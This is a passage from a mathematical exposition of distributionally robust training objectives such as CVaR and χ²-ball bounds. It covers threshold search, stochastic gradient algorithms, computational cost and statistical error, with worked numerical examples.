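again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Equality requires L = 1 + √r·(ℓ − μ)/σ, which starts from equal weights and tilts them in a straight line towards the higher losses. The formula is valid as long as no weight becomes negative. The example with the smallest loss reaches zero first, so the condition is

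r ≤ σ²/(μ − smallest loss)².

Duchi and Namkoong (2016) derive this condition for a finite sample in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. Zhai and colleagues state a stricter one for nonnegative losses, with μ² in the denominator. For the ten losses, μ = 5.5 and σ² = 8.25, so the exact condition allows r up to 0.41 and the stricter one up to 0.27. An r of 0.41 corresponds to a minimum share of α₀ = 0.71. At α₀ = 0.8, r is 0.25 and the objective is 5.5 + 0.5 × 2.87 = 6.94, compared with 6.5 for CVaR.

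Beyond that radius, the variance formula overstates the worst case. At r = 4, it gives 11.24 for the ten losses, although none of them is above 10. Minimising it can also reward a model for doing worse on easy examples. Raising the smallest loss from 1 to 2 lowers the formula's value to 11.06, because the losses become less spread out. The second-moment objective avoids this by taking the positive part of ℓ − η. It stays at 9.58 because both 1 and 2 are far below the threshold η.

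How small r must be for the variance formula to be exact depends on the distribution of the losses. If 5% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the formula is exact for r up to 19, or α₀ down to 0.05. When high losses are rare, the mean is close to the smallest loss, so the weights can shift far toward the high losses before any weight becomes negative.

The method in Duchi and Namkoong's 2016 paper guards against sampling error rather than protecting minorities. Its radius r shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so the smallest protected share, 1/(1 + r), approaches 1 as n grows. Duchi and Namkoong use robust optimisation because it preserves convexity. Adding a standard-deviation penalty directly can make a convex problem non-convex. For example, if the loss is |θ − X| and X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, the standard deviation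 has several local minima as a function of θ. The worst case over a χ² ball is convex in θ whenever the loss is, and it differs from the penalised average by at most r times the range of the losses.

Levy and colleagues also study a version that replaces the fixed radius ρ with a penalty, maximising E_Q[ℓ] minus λ times the divergence, including its factor of ½. When λ is at least the gap between the mean and the smallest loss, the maximum is the mean loss plus σ²/(2λ), which penalises the variance rather than the standard deviation. Adding λρ and minimising over λ recovers the fixed-radius version.

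### A family that includes CVaR

CVaR limits the largest value of L, and the second-moment objective limits the average of L². Limiting the average of Lᵏ, for any k above 1, gives a family that connects them. Duchi and Namkoong work with the Cressie–Read divergences, which can be written as

(E[Lᵏ] − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

At k = 2 this is the χ² divergence with the factor of ½. A subpopulation with share α₀ has L ≤ 1/α₀ and therefore E[Lᵏ] ≤ α₀^(−(k−1)). Using this as the limit on E[Lᵏ] turns Duchi and Namkoong's dual formula into

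minimum over η of (E[(ℓ − η)₊^q]/α₀)^(1/q) + η, where q = k/(k − 1).

The proof is the one above, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. At k = 2, q is also 2 and the formula is the second-moment objective with C = α₀^(−1/2). As k tends to infinity, q approaches 1 and the formula becomes CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong credit this family of objectives to Krokhmal, who proposed it in 2007 as a generalisation of CVaR to higher moments.

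The worst-case weights are proportional to (ℓ − η)₊^(q−1). They are flat above the threshold in the CVaR limit, linear in the excess at k = 2 and quadratic at k = 1.5. As k approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E[L log L], and the weights grow exponentially with the loss. The ten losses at α₀ = 0.2 give these results:

| k | Weight on the largest loss | Losses that carry weight | Objective |
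|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (CVaR) | 0.50 | 9 and 10 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 8 to 10 | 9.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 8 to 10 | 9.62 |
| 1 (Kullback–Leibler) | 0.77 | 1 to 10 | 9.71 |

At a fixed α₀, a smaller k never lowers the objective, because the set of permitted distributions grows. All the sets contain every subpopulation with share α₀ or more, and only the CVaR set contains nothing else. The losses must have a finite q-th moment, a requirement that becomes stronger as k decreases towards 1, and the Kullback–Leibler version is finite only if suitable exponentials of the loss have a finite average.

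The objective approaches CVaR as k increases only if α₀ stays fixed. If a modeller instead fixes the Cressie–Read divergence bound ρ and increases k, the coefficient (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) approaches 1 and the objective approaches the ordinary average loss. The same ρ therefore gives different amounts of protection at different k.

This comparison does not determine a best k. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of divergence and radius an important open question. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the χ² ball because it was easy to optimise and did better than other divergences in their trials.

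### When the bound is tight

Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when losses differ much more between groups than within them. In the extreme case, the worst group makes up at least α₀ of the population, and all its members have the same loss, which is the highest in the population. The objective then equals the group's average loss, because it can't be below that average or above the largest loss. They illustrate a similar case with the absolute loss |θ − Z| and a 10% minority. ERM's estimate is about −1, in the majority group, while the robust estimate is close to 0, midway between the groups, and the objective is only slightly above the minority's average loss.

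Variation within groups loosens the bound. Suppose two groups each make up half the data, and α₀ = 0.5. If everyone in one group has a loss of 2 and everyone in the other has a loss of 0, the second-moment objective is 2, which equals the worst group's average. Now suppose a fifth of each group has a loss of 5 and everyone else has a loss of 0. Each group now averages 1, and the population average is still 1. But CVaR is 2 and the second-moment objective is 3, because neither accounts for the high losses being spread evenly across the groups.

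Classification error is a particularly bad case. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst distribution can consist entirely of mistakes, an observation that Hashimoto and colleagues credit to Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama. With error rate e and C = α₀^(−1/2), the second-moment objective is

e + √((1/α₀ − 1)·e(1 − e))

until e reaches α₀, and 1 from then on. At α₀ = 0.2, an error rate of 5% gives 0.49, against 0.25 for CVaR. Models with error rates of 20% and 40% both score 1, so the objective cannot rank them. With the coefficient that Hashimoto and colleagues print, the objective already reaches 1 at an error rate of 3%. Losses that vary with the model's confidence, such as the logarithmic loss, avoid this particular ceiling.

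A loose bound can also direct training towards the wrong group. Hashimoto and colleagues identify the worst case as a small α₀ combined with a group that has a low average loss but a tail of high losses, where the tail's share of the population is about α₀. Suppose a majority makes up 90% of the data. A ninth of its members, or 10% of the population, have a loss of 10 and the rest have none, so its average loss is 1.1. Everyone in the minority has a loss of 3, so the minority is the worst-off group. At α₀ = 0.1, both CVaR and the second-moment objective equal 10, and all the weight falls on the majority's high-loss members. The minority has no influence on training until those losses come down.

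## Finding the threshold: binary search and stochastic methods

Training with the second-moment objective means choosing a model θ and a threshold η that together minimise

F(θ, η) = C·√E[(ℓ(θ; Z) − η)₊²] + η.

Hashimoto and colleagues separate the two choices. Their 2018 procedure runs as follows:

1. Fix a value of η.
2. Train the model to minimise E[(ℓ − η)₊²], and call the result θ̂(η).
3. Compute F(θ̂(η), η).
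4. Adjust η and repeat until F stops falling.

The second step can leave out C, the square root and the added η, because none of them affects which θ is best once η is fixed. The remaining objective is an ordinary average over examples, so any software that trains by stochastic gradient descent can minimise it after a one-line change to the loss.

### Why a search over η works

Let f(η) be the smallest value of F over all permitted models at threshold η. If the loss is convex in θ and the set of permitted models is convex, then f is convex. To see this, take two thresholds η₁ and η₂ with best models θ₁ and θ₂, and a weight t between 0 and 1. The mixed model tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂ is also permitted, so f at the mixed threshold tη₁ + (1 − t)η₂ is at most the value of F at the mixed model and threshold. Because F is jointly convex in θ and η, that value is at most t·f(η₁) + (1 − t)·f(η₂).

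A convex function of one variable has no false minima, but its value at a single point doesn't reveal on which side the minimum lies. The slope does. The derivative of E[(ℓ − η)₊²] with respect to η is −2E[(ℓ − η)₊], so

slope = 1 − C·E[(ℓ − η)₊]/√E[(ℓ − η)₊²].

This formula holds the model fixed, but in the convex case it also gives the slope of f at the trained model. A small change in η does change the best model, but because θ̂(η) already minimises F at that η, the change in model has no first-order effect. The search raises η when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. It stops when the slope is zero, which means

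(E[(ℓ − η)₊])²/E[(ℓ − η)₊²] = 1/C².

CVaR's condition is P(ℓ > η) = α₀. It agrees with the second-moment condition if C = α₀^(−1/2) and every loss above η exceeds it by the same amount, since the ratio on the left of the second-moment condition then equals P(ℓ > η). Unequal excesses make the ratio smaller than P(ℓ > η), because it is an effective share of the data that counts examples with relatively small excesses less. With this C, the second-moment search therefore stops with at least a share α₀ of the losses above η, and often more. The ratio changes continuously with η, whereas P(ℓ > η) jumps each time η passes a loss.

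For the ten losses 1, 2, …, 10 with C = √5, the target ratio is 0.2. Halving the interval from 0 to 10 gives these steps:

| η | Share of losses above η | Ratio | Slope | F | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.409 | −0.430 | 10.244 | up |
| 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.231 | −0.076 | 9.592 | up |
| 8.75 | 0.2 | 0.138 | +0.168 | 9.651 | down |
| 8.125 | 0.2 | 0.177 | +0.060 | 9.588 | down |
| 7.8125 | 0.3 | 0.204 | −0.009 | 9.578 | up |

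The exact minimum of F is 9.577, at η ≈ 7.845, so five evaluations bring F within 0.0002 of it. A search for the CVaR threshold at α₀ = 0.2 could have stopped at the third step, where exactly two of the ten losses lie above η.

The code needs to handle two special cases. When no loss exceeds η, the slope formula gives 0/0, but F equals η there, so the slope is 1 and the search should move down. The best threshold can also be negative even when no loss is negative. For example, if 5% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the best η for C = √5 is about −0.06, so a search interval that starts at zero would miss it.

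### Retraining at every step

The ten losses above stay the same throughout the search. In the full procedure the model changes with η, and so do its losses. In the noiseless 90/10 mixture, with α₀ = 0.5 and C = √2, a search between 0 and 1 goes like this:

| η | Best guess at this η | Slope | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.193 | +0.006 | 0.9601 |
| 0.25 | −0.278 | −0.067 | 0.9678 |
| 0.375 | −0.237 | −0.031 | 0.9616 |
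| 0.4375 | −0.215 | −0.013 | 0.9603 |

The search is converging to η = 0.48, where the best guess is −0.2 and F is 0.96. F changes by less than 1% across these four runs, but the minority's loss varies more, from 1.42 at η = 0.5 to 1.63 at η = 0.25.

Every row requires a full training run, although each run can start from the previous model. Few runs are needed because each one halves the search interval, so ten runs reduce its width by a factor of about a thousand. The slope of F always lies between 1 − C and 1, so an error of δ in η raises F by at most δ times the larger of 1 and C − 1.

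### A fixed threshold for neural networks

For a large network, even ten training runs may be too many. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that the modeller can treat η as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate. A poor η may give a worse model, but F still bounds the worst group's average loss at every threshold, as long as C is large enough for the smallest group. The modeller can also compare runs by their values of F without group labels.

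The threshold η controls how strongly training concentrates on high losses. With η far below every loss, the weights are nearly equal and training approaches ERM. If some model keeps every loss at or below η, training cannot improve on that model. In the mixture, this happens at η = 1. At η = 1.44, every guess from −0.2 to 0.2 brings the training objective to zero, so all of them minimise it. A network flexible enough to fit its training data can bring the objective to zero at quite low thresholds.

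Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so a search over η can end with the wrong model. Suppose that training can produce only two models. Model A has a loss of 6 on every example, and model B has a loss of 10 on 5% of examples and 0 on the rest. With C = √5, the smallest F is 6 for A and about 4.86 for B, so B is better. At η = 5, however, F is 7.24 for A and 7.50 for B, so training picks A. The slope of F for A is negative there, so the search moves up to η = 6 and ends with A, never returning to the low thresholds at which training would have picked B.

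Non-convex training may also fail to find the best model at a given η, in which case the computed F is higher than f(η). For any fixed network, however, F is convex in η because the network's losses are constants. After training, a modeller can therefore bisect over η without retraining to obtain the tightest bound for that network.

### Bisection for example weights

Levy and colleagues instead use bisection to find the worst-case weights for the current losses. They need these weights at every step because their algorithms update the model by gradient descent on the robust objective itself. Given n losses, they bisect over η until the stopping condition above holds, then compute the weights for the gradient step from the excesses.

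This inner search involves no training. For losses between 0 and B and an accuracy of ε, it takes time of order n·log(B/ε), which is usually far less than the time needed to compute n gradients for a model with many parameters. The ten-loss table shows a search of this kind. Stopping at η = 7.8125 would give the losses 10, 9 and 8 weights of 0.614, 0.333 and 0.053, close to the exact 0.622, 0.333 and 0.045. For CVaR, sorting the losses is enough to find the threshold.

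Using all N training examples in every step gives the full-batch subgradient method. It is exact, but each update requires a pass over the whole dataset.

### Why mini-batch gradients are biased

ERM avoids that computation by estimating the gradient from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The estimate is right on average because the expected average of a random sample equals the average of the dataset. This doesn't hold for the robust objective, because an example's weight depends on how its loss ranks against the others, and its rank in a small batch can differ greatly from its rank in the dataset.

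For the ten losses, the correct CVaR at α₀ = 0.2 is 9.5. In a batch of five drawn with replacement, the worst fifth is the single highest loss, which has an expected value of 8.79. In batches of ten, the worst two losses average 9.09. The same sampling error affects the gradients. A loss of 7 is outside the true tail and should get no weight, but it is the highest loss in about 9% of batches of five, where it gets all the weight.

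On average, the batch value is no higher than the true objective. The true objective is the minimum over η of an average, and minimising over η separately for each batch gives values whose average cannot exceed that minimum. For CVaR, Levy and colleagues describe the objective that mini-batch training minimises as a tail average with a gradual cutoff rather than a sharp one. The cutoff sharpens as batches grow, so a large enough batch brings the solution's value within any chosen distance of the best value.

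In 2020, Kawaguchi and Lu proposed a training method that uses only the k highest losses in each batch. It was not designed as a CVaR method, but Levy and colleagues observe that it is essentially the mini-batch method for CVaR, with α₀ = k/n for batches of n. For instance, keeping the worst 8 of 64 examples corresponds to α₀ = 0.125.

### Updating the threshold with the model

For CVaR, stochastic gradient descent can avoid the bias entirely by treating η as one more parameter, because the dual formula η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α₀ is an average over examples for any θ and η. At each step, the algorithm draws one example. If the example's loss is above η, the algorithm takes a gradient step on θ multiplied by 1/α₀ and raises η by 1/α₀ − 1 times η's step size. Otherwise, it leaves θ unchanged and lowers η by one step size.

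With α₀ = 0.05, η rises by 19 units after a loss above it and falls by 1 unit after a loss at or below it. The rises and falls balance when one loss in twenty is above η, which is the CVaR condition. The algorithm therefore tracks the quantile during training, without sorting the losses or running a separate search.

The drawback is that the updates are noisy. Near the solution, 95% of the draws leave the model unchanged, and the other 5% move it twenty times as far as an ordinary step would. When η is temporarily too low, many more steps are this large. Levy and colleagues' worst-case guarantee allows for this, so the number of gradients it requires is proportional to 1/α₀².

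### A multilevel estimate

Levy and colleagues get a better guarantee by estimating the gradient of a very large batch while using far fewer examples on average. They adapt Blanchet and Glynn's multilevel Monte Carlo method, which starts with a small batch and adds a random correction.

The algorithm draws a whole number J, equal to 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on up to a maximum. It then draws 2ᴶ·n₀ examples, where n₀ is the small batch size. It computes the robust gradient on all these examples and subtracts the average of the robust gradients on their two halves. On average, this difference is the change in the gradient from doubling the batch size. The algorithm divides the difference by the probability of drawing that J, then adds the gradient on the first n₀ examples.

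Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely large batches occur, so the expected corrections add up to the changes in expected gradient from n₀ to 2n₀, from 2n₀ to 4n₀ and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the expected gradient at the maximum batch size. With n₀ = 10 and J at most 10, that maximum is 10,240 examples, but the algorithm draws only 110 on average. However, the gradient is noisier because rare corrections get large multipliers. In experiments, Levy and colleagues found the method slower than ordinary mini-batches with a well-tuned size.

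### Why the χ² constraint is harder

The second-moment objective contains the square root of an average, so a single example doesn't give an unbiased gradient for θ and η together. A second extra variable, λ, removes the root. The objective equals the smallest value, over η and λ > 0, of

E[(ℓ − η)₊²]/(2λ) + λC²/2 + η,

because the best λ is √E[(ℓ − η)₊²]/C, and substituting it gives back F. (If no loss exceeds η, the smallest value is a limit as λ goes to 0.) For a fixed λ, this is an average over examples, and it corresponds to the penalised version of the problem.

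Dividing by λ can make the gradients enormous, because the best λ is close to zero when few losses exceed η or all exceed it only slightly. In the 90/10 mixture at α₀ = 0.2, for example, the best guess gives everyone a loss of 1, the best η is also 1, and λ shrinks to zero. Levy and colleagues report that Namkoong and Duchi tried descending on all the variables together and found that it did not converge in practice. Applying the multilevel estimator directly to the constrained objective doesn't solve the problem either, because the estimator's variance can be too large for a guarantee.

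Levy and colleagues instead restrict λ to a range that excludes very small values, which reduces accuracy by a known amount. They split the range into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, run the multilevel method on each, and keep the best model. Gradient sizes vary much less within an interval, so the algorithm can use suitable step sizes. A single run over the whole range would need on the order of 1/ε⁵ gradients, and splitting the range lowers this to 1/ε³.

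### Counting gradients

The standard way to compare these algorithms is to count the single-example gradients they need to bring the objective within ε of its minimum. Levy and colleagues give the following counts, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for convex losses that change at a bounded rate as the model changes. Here N is the number of training examples, d is the number of model parameters, ρ is the limit on the χ² divergence (defined with the factor of ½), and λ is now a fixed penalty.

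| Method | CVaR | χ² constraint | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch subgradient | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
| Descent on model and η together | 1/(α₀²ε²) | – | 1/(λ²ε²) |
| Full-batch descent on a subsample | – | ρ²d/ε⁴ | – |
| Stochastic primal-dual | N/ε² | Nρ/ε² | – |
| Multilevel | 1/(α₀ε²) | ρ/ε³ | 1/(λε²) |
| Lower bound for any such algorithm | 1/(α₀ε²) | ρ/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

ERM needs on the order of 1/ε² gradients, so optimising CVaR instead multiplies the worst-case number by 1/α₀, whatever the size of the dataset. The lower bound rules out any general improvement. With a million examples, α₀ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 10 billion gradients for the full-batch method, 4 million for joint descent on θ and η, 200,000 for the multilevel method, and 10,000 for ERM. The formulas omit constants, so these figures are useful only for rough comparison.

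The second-moment objective requires more computation. Protecting the same 5% share requires ρ = 9.5, which raises the multilevel count to about 9.5 million. The lower bound is only 95,000, and Levy and colleagues leave open which figure is closer to the truth.

### Faster algorithms since 2020

One line of work treats robust training as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the example weights. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) have the second player draw a group in each round. The model takes a gradient step on an example from that group, and the group's weight then rises in line with the loss divided by the probability of drawing the group, which compensates for groups that are rarely drawn. For m labelled groups, the method needs on the order of m/ε² gradients, and they prove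 that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

If every example is its own group and each weight has a cap, the same game minimises CVaR on the dataset. For this case, Soma and colleagues remove a logarithmic factor from an earlier guarantee by Curi and colleagues and avoid a sampling step whose computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. But the number of groups, m, now equals the number of examples, N, so the count still grows with the dataset, while the multilevel method's does not. Their proof of optimality covers group DRO but not this case.

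Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, reduce the computation needed to reach high accuracy. Their algorithm solves a series of small problems, each confined to a ball around the current model. Inside a small enough ball no loss can change much, so worst-case weights computed once at the centre remain nearly right. The algorithm draws examples according to those weights and corrects for the small differences. They also show that if no loss changes by more than the distance the model moves, the best threshold doesn't either, so the threshold from one step is a good starting point for the next.

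Their count is of order N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε², and it holds for any limit on a divergence of this type. With a million examples and ε = 0.01, this is about 22 million, compared with 9.5 million for the multilevel method on the second-moment objective. At ε = 0.001, it is about 101 million, compared with 9.5 billion for the multilevel method. The better choice therefore depends on how much accuracy the modeller needs, and very high accuracy on the training objective has little value if the sampling error is larger than ε.

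Methods for penalised problems can converge even faster when both the model's objective and the penalty on the weights are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The error can then shrink by a constant factor per round, so the number of rounds depends on log(1/ε) rather than a power of 1/ε. An earlier method had this guarantee only if the penalty was large relative to the number of examples. *Drago* (2024) develops a mini-batch algorithm that aims to remove this restriction for divergence-based sets and for objectives that average CVaRs over several tail sizes.

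Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026) present the newest approach in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Their algorithm alternates between training the model and updating the distribution from which it draws examples. Over time this distribution concentrates on the tail, so the algorithm wastes fewer draws on examples that have no effect on CVaR training.

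Sampling directly from the current tail would be risky because an example outside it would have no chance of selection, so the algorithm would not detect a later rise in its loss. Asness and colleagues therefore keep every example's probability strictly between zero and its cap. They prove convergence for convex losses and report better performance than other stochastic methods on portfolio and classification problems. The gain should be largest at small α₀, where ordinary sampling wastes the most draws.

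### Guarantees without convexity

All the counts above assume convex losses. Finding the global minimum for a neural network is intractable in general, so theorists settle for a model where the norm of the objective's gradient is at most ε. Such a model may be a poor local solution, and ε now bounds the gradient norm rather than the distance from the best value, so counts for nonconvex losses are not comparable with those above.

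Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove a guarantee of order 1/ε⁴ for penalised objectives, including the χ² penalty. This is also the best possible order for ordinary smooth non-convex training. Squaring the excess made the result difficult to prove because it causes the gradient noise and curvature to grow with the loss. In their example, a loss that grows like x² produces a robust objective that grows like x⁴, and no single step size suits the whole range. They therefore fix the length of each step and use momentum, which averages the gradient's direction over recent steps.

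Jin and colleagues also show that training need not find the exact threshold. If the gradients with respect to θ and η are both small enough, the model is nearly stationary for the true robust objective. Their main theorem doesn't cover CVaR itself, because CVaR has a kink at the threshold, but they obtain the same order for a smoothed version with plain stochastic gradient descent.

The constrained problem is again harder. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep λ above a small positive floor λ₀, which changes the objective by at most 2λ₀ρ, and update λ and η alongside the model. For the χ² constraint, they prove an upper bound on the computation of order 1/ε¹¹. This bound is a poor guide to typical training runs, and they report that their method outperformed existing ones in numerical tests. Fixing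 η as a hyperparameter avoids λ, since E[(ℓ − η)₊²] contains no division, but the modeller then has to find a good η by trial.

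## How the minimum subpopulation size sets the statistical error

Lowering α₀ extends the guarantee to smaller groups, but it also means the objective averages over fewer examples. On n examples, CVaR at level α₀ is an average over about α₀n of them. With 10,000 examples, it averages over about 2,000 at α₀ = 0.2 and only 100 at α₀ = 0.01. An average over 100 examples varies more from sample to sample than one over 2,000, and so do its gradients.

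Papers use "variance" for three quantities. The spread of the losses, σ², measures how much one model's losses differ between examples. It is a property of the model and the population, so collecting more data does not reduce it. The error of the estimated objective is the gap between W(θ) on a sample and W(θ) in the population, which shrinks with more data. Gradient noise is the variation in training steps from one mini-batch to the next, and larger batches reduce it.

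*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to derive a guarantee for subgroups of tasks from the spread of an agent's gains after an update. If the average gain is more than three times the standard deviation of gains across tasks, every subgroup with at least 10% of the tasks gains on average.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

The CVaR estimate has the same downward bias on a whole dataset as on a mini-batch, because the threshold is optimised separately for each sample. Suppose that a share α₀ of the population has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so that the true CVaR is 1. A sample with too few high losses gives an estimate below 1, and samples with too many can't offset this because no estimate can exceed the largest loss. With n = 10,000, the estimate is too low by about 0.008 on average at α₀ = 0.2 and by about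 0.04 at α₀ = 0.01.

For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most of order B/√(α₀n). All-or-nothing losses like these reach that order, so a better bound needs a further assumption. For example, the shortfall is of order 1/n if the loss quantile changes at a bounded rate as the quantile level changes, which rules out gaps in the distribution of losses. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shortfall is (1 − α₀)/(2(n + 1)) when α₀n is a whole number. At n = 10,000 and α₀ = 0.01, this is about 0.00005, some 800 times smaller than in the all-or-nothing case.

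The χ² constraint has a similar bound, of order B√((1 + ρ)·log n/n), where ρ is the limit on the χ² divergence, defined with a factor of ½. Protecting a subpopulation of share α₀ requires 1 + ρ = (1 + 1/α₀)/2, so this bound has the same dependence on α₀ up to a constant factor.

These results also cover mini-batches, with n as the batch size. A batch of 64 at α₀ = 0.05 has only about three examples in its tail, so the bound is too loose to guarantee a small error. However, Levy and colleagues found in their experiments that the error became negligible with batches as small as 10.

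Training lowers the estimate further because it selects the model with the lowest estimated objective, which favours models whose estimates happen to be too low. The final training value therefore underestimates the objective on new data, even without any distribution shift.

### The size of the error for one model

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives an explicit bound on the error in either direction, which it takes from a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning by Wang, Kallus and Sun. For independent losses between 0 and 1, the estimated CVaR is within

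√(3·log(2/β)/(nα₀)) + 15·log(2/β)/(nα₀)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − β, provided that n ≥ 25·log(2/β). For 95% confidence, β is 0.05, log(2/β) is 3.69 and n must be at least 93. The model must be fixed in advance, so the bound suits a test set better than the data used for training.

| α₀ | Tail examples among 10,000 | Error bound at n = 10,000 | n for an error bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
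| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.10 | 10,300 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 20,700 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.26 | 41,300 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.89 | 206,500 |

At α₀ = 0.01, the bound is almost useless because the CVaR of such losses must lie between 0 and 1. The last column grows in proportion to 1/α₀ because an error bound of 0.1 requires about 2,065 tail examples at every α₀. Tightening the bound to 0.05 requires about 6,450. For very small errors, the first term dominates, and halving the error requires four times as many examples.

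Typical errors are much smaller than these bounds. If a share α₀/2 of the population has a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, about 95% of samples of 10,000 give an error below 0.03 at α₀ = 0.2 and below 0.14 at α₀ = 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, happens to give the same two figures for the average losses of labelled groups with 2,000 and 100 members. Not knowing who belongs to the group therefore makes the constants worse but doesn't change the order of the error.

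### No estimator can do better in general

No estimator can escape the dependence on α₀n, as a comparison of two populations shows. In population A, 0.5% of examples have a loss of 1, and in population B, 0.5125% do. All other losses are 0. At α₀ = 0.01, the CVaR is 0.5 in A and 0.5125 in B. A sample of 10,000 contains on average 50 high losses if drawn from A and 51.25 if drawn from B, but chance alone moves the count by about 7 either way, so no procedure can reliably tell which population the sample came from.

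An estimator that was always within half the gap of the right answer could tell A from B, so no such estimator exists. Any estimator is off by 0.00625 or more, with a probability of nearly 40%, in at least one of the two populations.

The general argument compares two distributions with high-loss shares of α₀/2 and α₀/2 + c√(α₀/n), where c is at most ⅛ and α₀n is at least 1. Their CVaRs differ by c/√(α₀n). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corresponding distributions of n-example samples is at most 16c²/3, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs between these sample distributions by at most √(8/3)·c, or about 0.2 at c = ⅛. The worst-case error is therefore at least of order 1/√(α₀n), which matches the upper bound. Levy and colleagues use a similar pair of distributions to prove their lower bound of order 1/(α₀ε²) for training.

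### When a smaller α₀ does not raise the error

The order 1/√(α₀n) is a worst case over all distributions of bounded losses. For one distribution, the large-sample variance of the estimate is about

(v + (1 − α₀)(m − η)²)/(α₀n),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses above the threshold η, and a share α₀ of the losses lies above it. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering α₀ from 0.2 to 0.01 also makes the tail narrower. The standard error at n = 10,000 then falls from 0.0024 to 0.0006. Lowering α₀ is most damaging when the losses in the tail are far above the threshold or very different from each other, and a modeller can check this by estimating m, v and η.

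Unbounded losses make the dependence on α₀ stronger. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that E[ℓ^(1+λ)] is at most M for some λ up to 1. Their error bound for a fixed model is

(2/α₀)·M^(1/(1+λ))·(log(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where δ is the probability that it fails. At λ = 1, the error is of order 1/(α₀√n), so lowering α₀ from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies it by 5 instead of by √5. The additional factor arises because a limit on E[ℓ²] allows losses as large as √(M/α₀) in a tail with share α₀. At λ = ½, the error falls only as n^(−1/3). Mulumudi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so only stronger assumptions about the losses can improve these rates.

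### Noise in the gradients

Levy and colleagues show that if every example's gradient has norm at most G, the variance of the CVaR gradient on a batch of n examples is at most of order G²/(α₀n). The corresponding bound for ERM is G²/n. At α₀ = 0.05, a CVaR batch may therefore need to be up to 20 times as large to keep the gradient's variance equally low.

The proof replaces one random example in the batch and follows the change in the worst-case weights. If the replacement gets more weight than the original, every other weight falls or stays the same. Because the weights add up to 1, the total absolute change is exactly twice the change for that example. Since no weight can exceed 1/(α₀n), the gradient cannot move far on average. The Efron–Stein inequality then uses this limit to bound the variance.

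The same guarantee fails for the χ² constraint. For every batch size, Levy and colleagues construct a problem in which the gradient variance is at least of order ρ. The weights under this constraint depend on relative differences in loss, however small the absolute differences are. Suppose half the examples have slightly higher losses than the other half, the two halves have opposite gradients, and one example in n has a far larger loss. About 37% of batches of size n miss the extreme example, and in those the small differences determine the weights and produce a large gradient. In the other batches, the extreme loss makes those differences irrelevant, and the opposite gradients nearly cancel. Increasing the batch size doesn't reduce the variance if the extreme example becomes proportionally rarer.

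### From one model to all permitted models

Training selects the model with the lowest estimated objective, so the estimates have to be accurate for all candidate models at once. If every estimate is within Δ of its true value, the trained model's true objective is at most 2Δ above the best possible, because the trained model's estimate is no higher than the best model's and each of these two estimates can be off by Δ.

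Duchi and Namkoong obtain such a guarantee by covering the set of models with a finite grid and requiring accuracy at every grid point. If the models have d parameters and the loss changes at a bounded rate as the parameters vary, the bound grows roughly with √(d·log n). In the heavy-tailed setting, Mulumudi and colleagues replace log(2/δ) with d·log n + log(1/δ), up to constants. Here d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is. They extend this result to data whose correlations fade exponentially over time, where the effective sample size drops to about n/log n.

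The constants in such results can be very large. For a single fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the explicit bound that Duchi and Namkoong give for the second-moment objective at α₀ = 0.2 and n = 10,000 is about 5.2, several times the range of the losses. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 45 million examples. The theorem is useful for showing how the error scales with n, but a modeller cannot use it to judge whether 10,000 examples are enough. With millions of parameters, as in a neural network, the factor of √d makes this kind of guarantee even less informative.

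### Larger sets need more data

In the Cressie–Read family, a smaller k allows more distributions at the same α₀. For losses between 0 and M, a fixed k above 1 and a fixed radius, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error falls as

n^(−1/max(q, 2)), where q = k/(k − 1),

up to logarithmic factors. They prove lower bounds of the same order, both for estimating the objective and for minimising it. For k of 2 or more, this is the ordinary rate, 1/√n. Below 2, it slows down.

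The reason is that the dual objective contains the q-th root of an average of q-th powers, and a large q makes it very sensitive to rare, high losses that a sample may not contain. Suppose that one example in 10,000 has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. A sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing the high loss, which would make the estimated objective zero. The last column of the table below gives the true objective at α₀ = 0.2.

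| k | Order of the error | Data needed to cut the error tenfold | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
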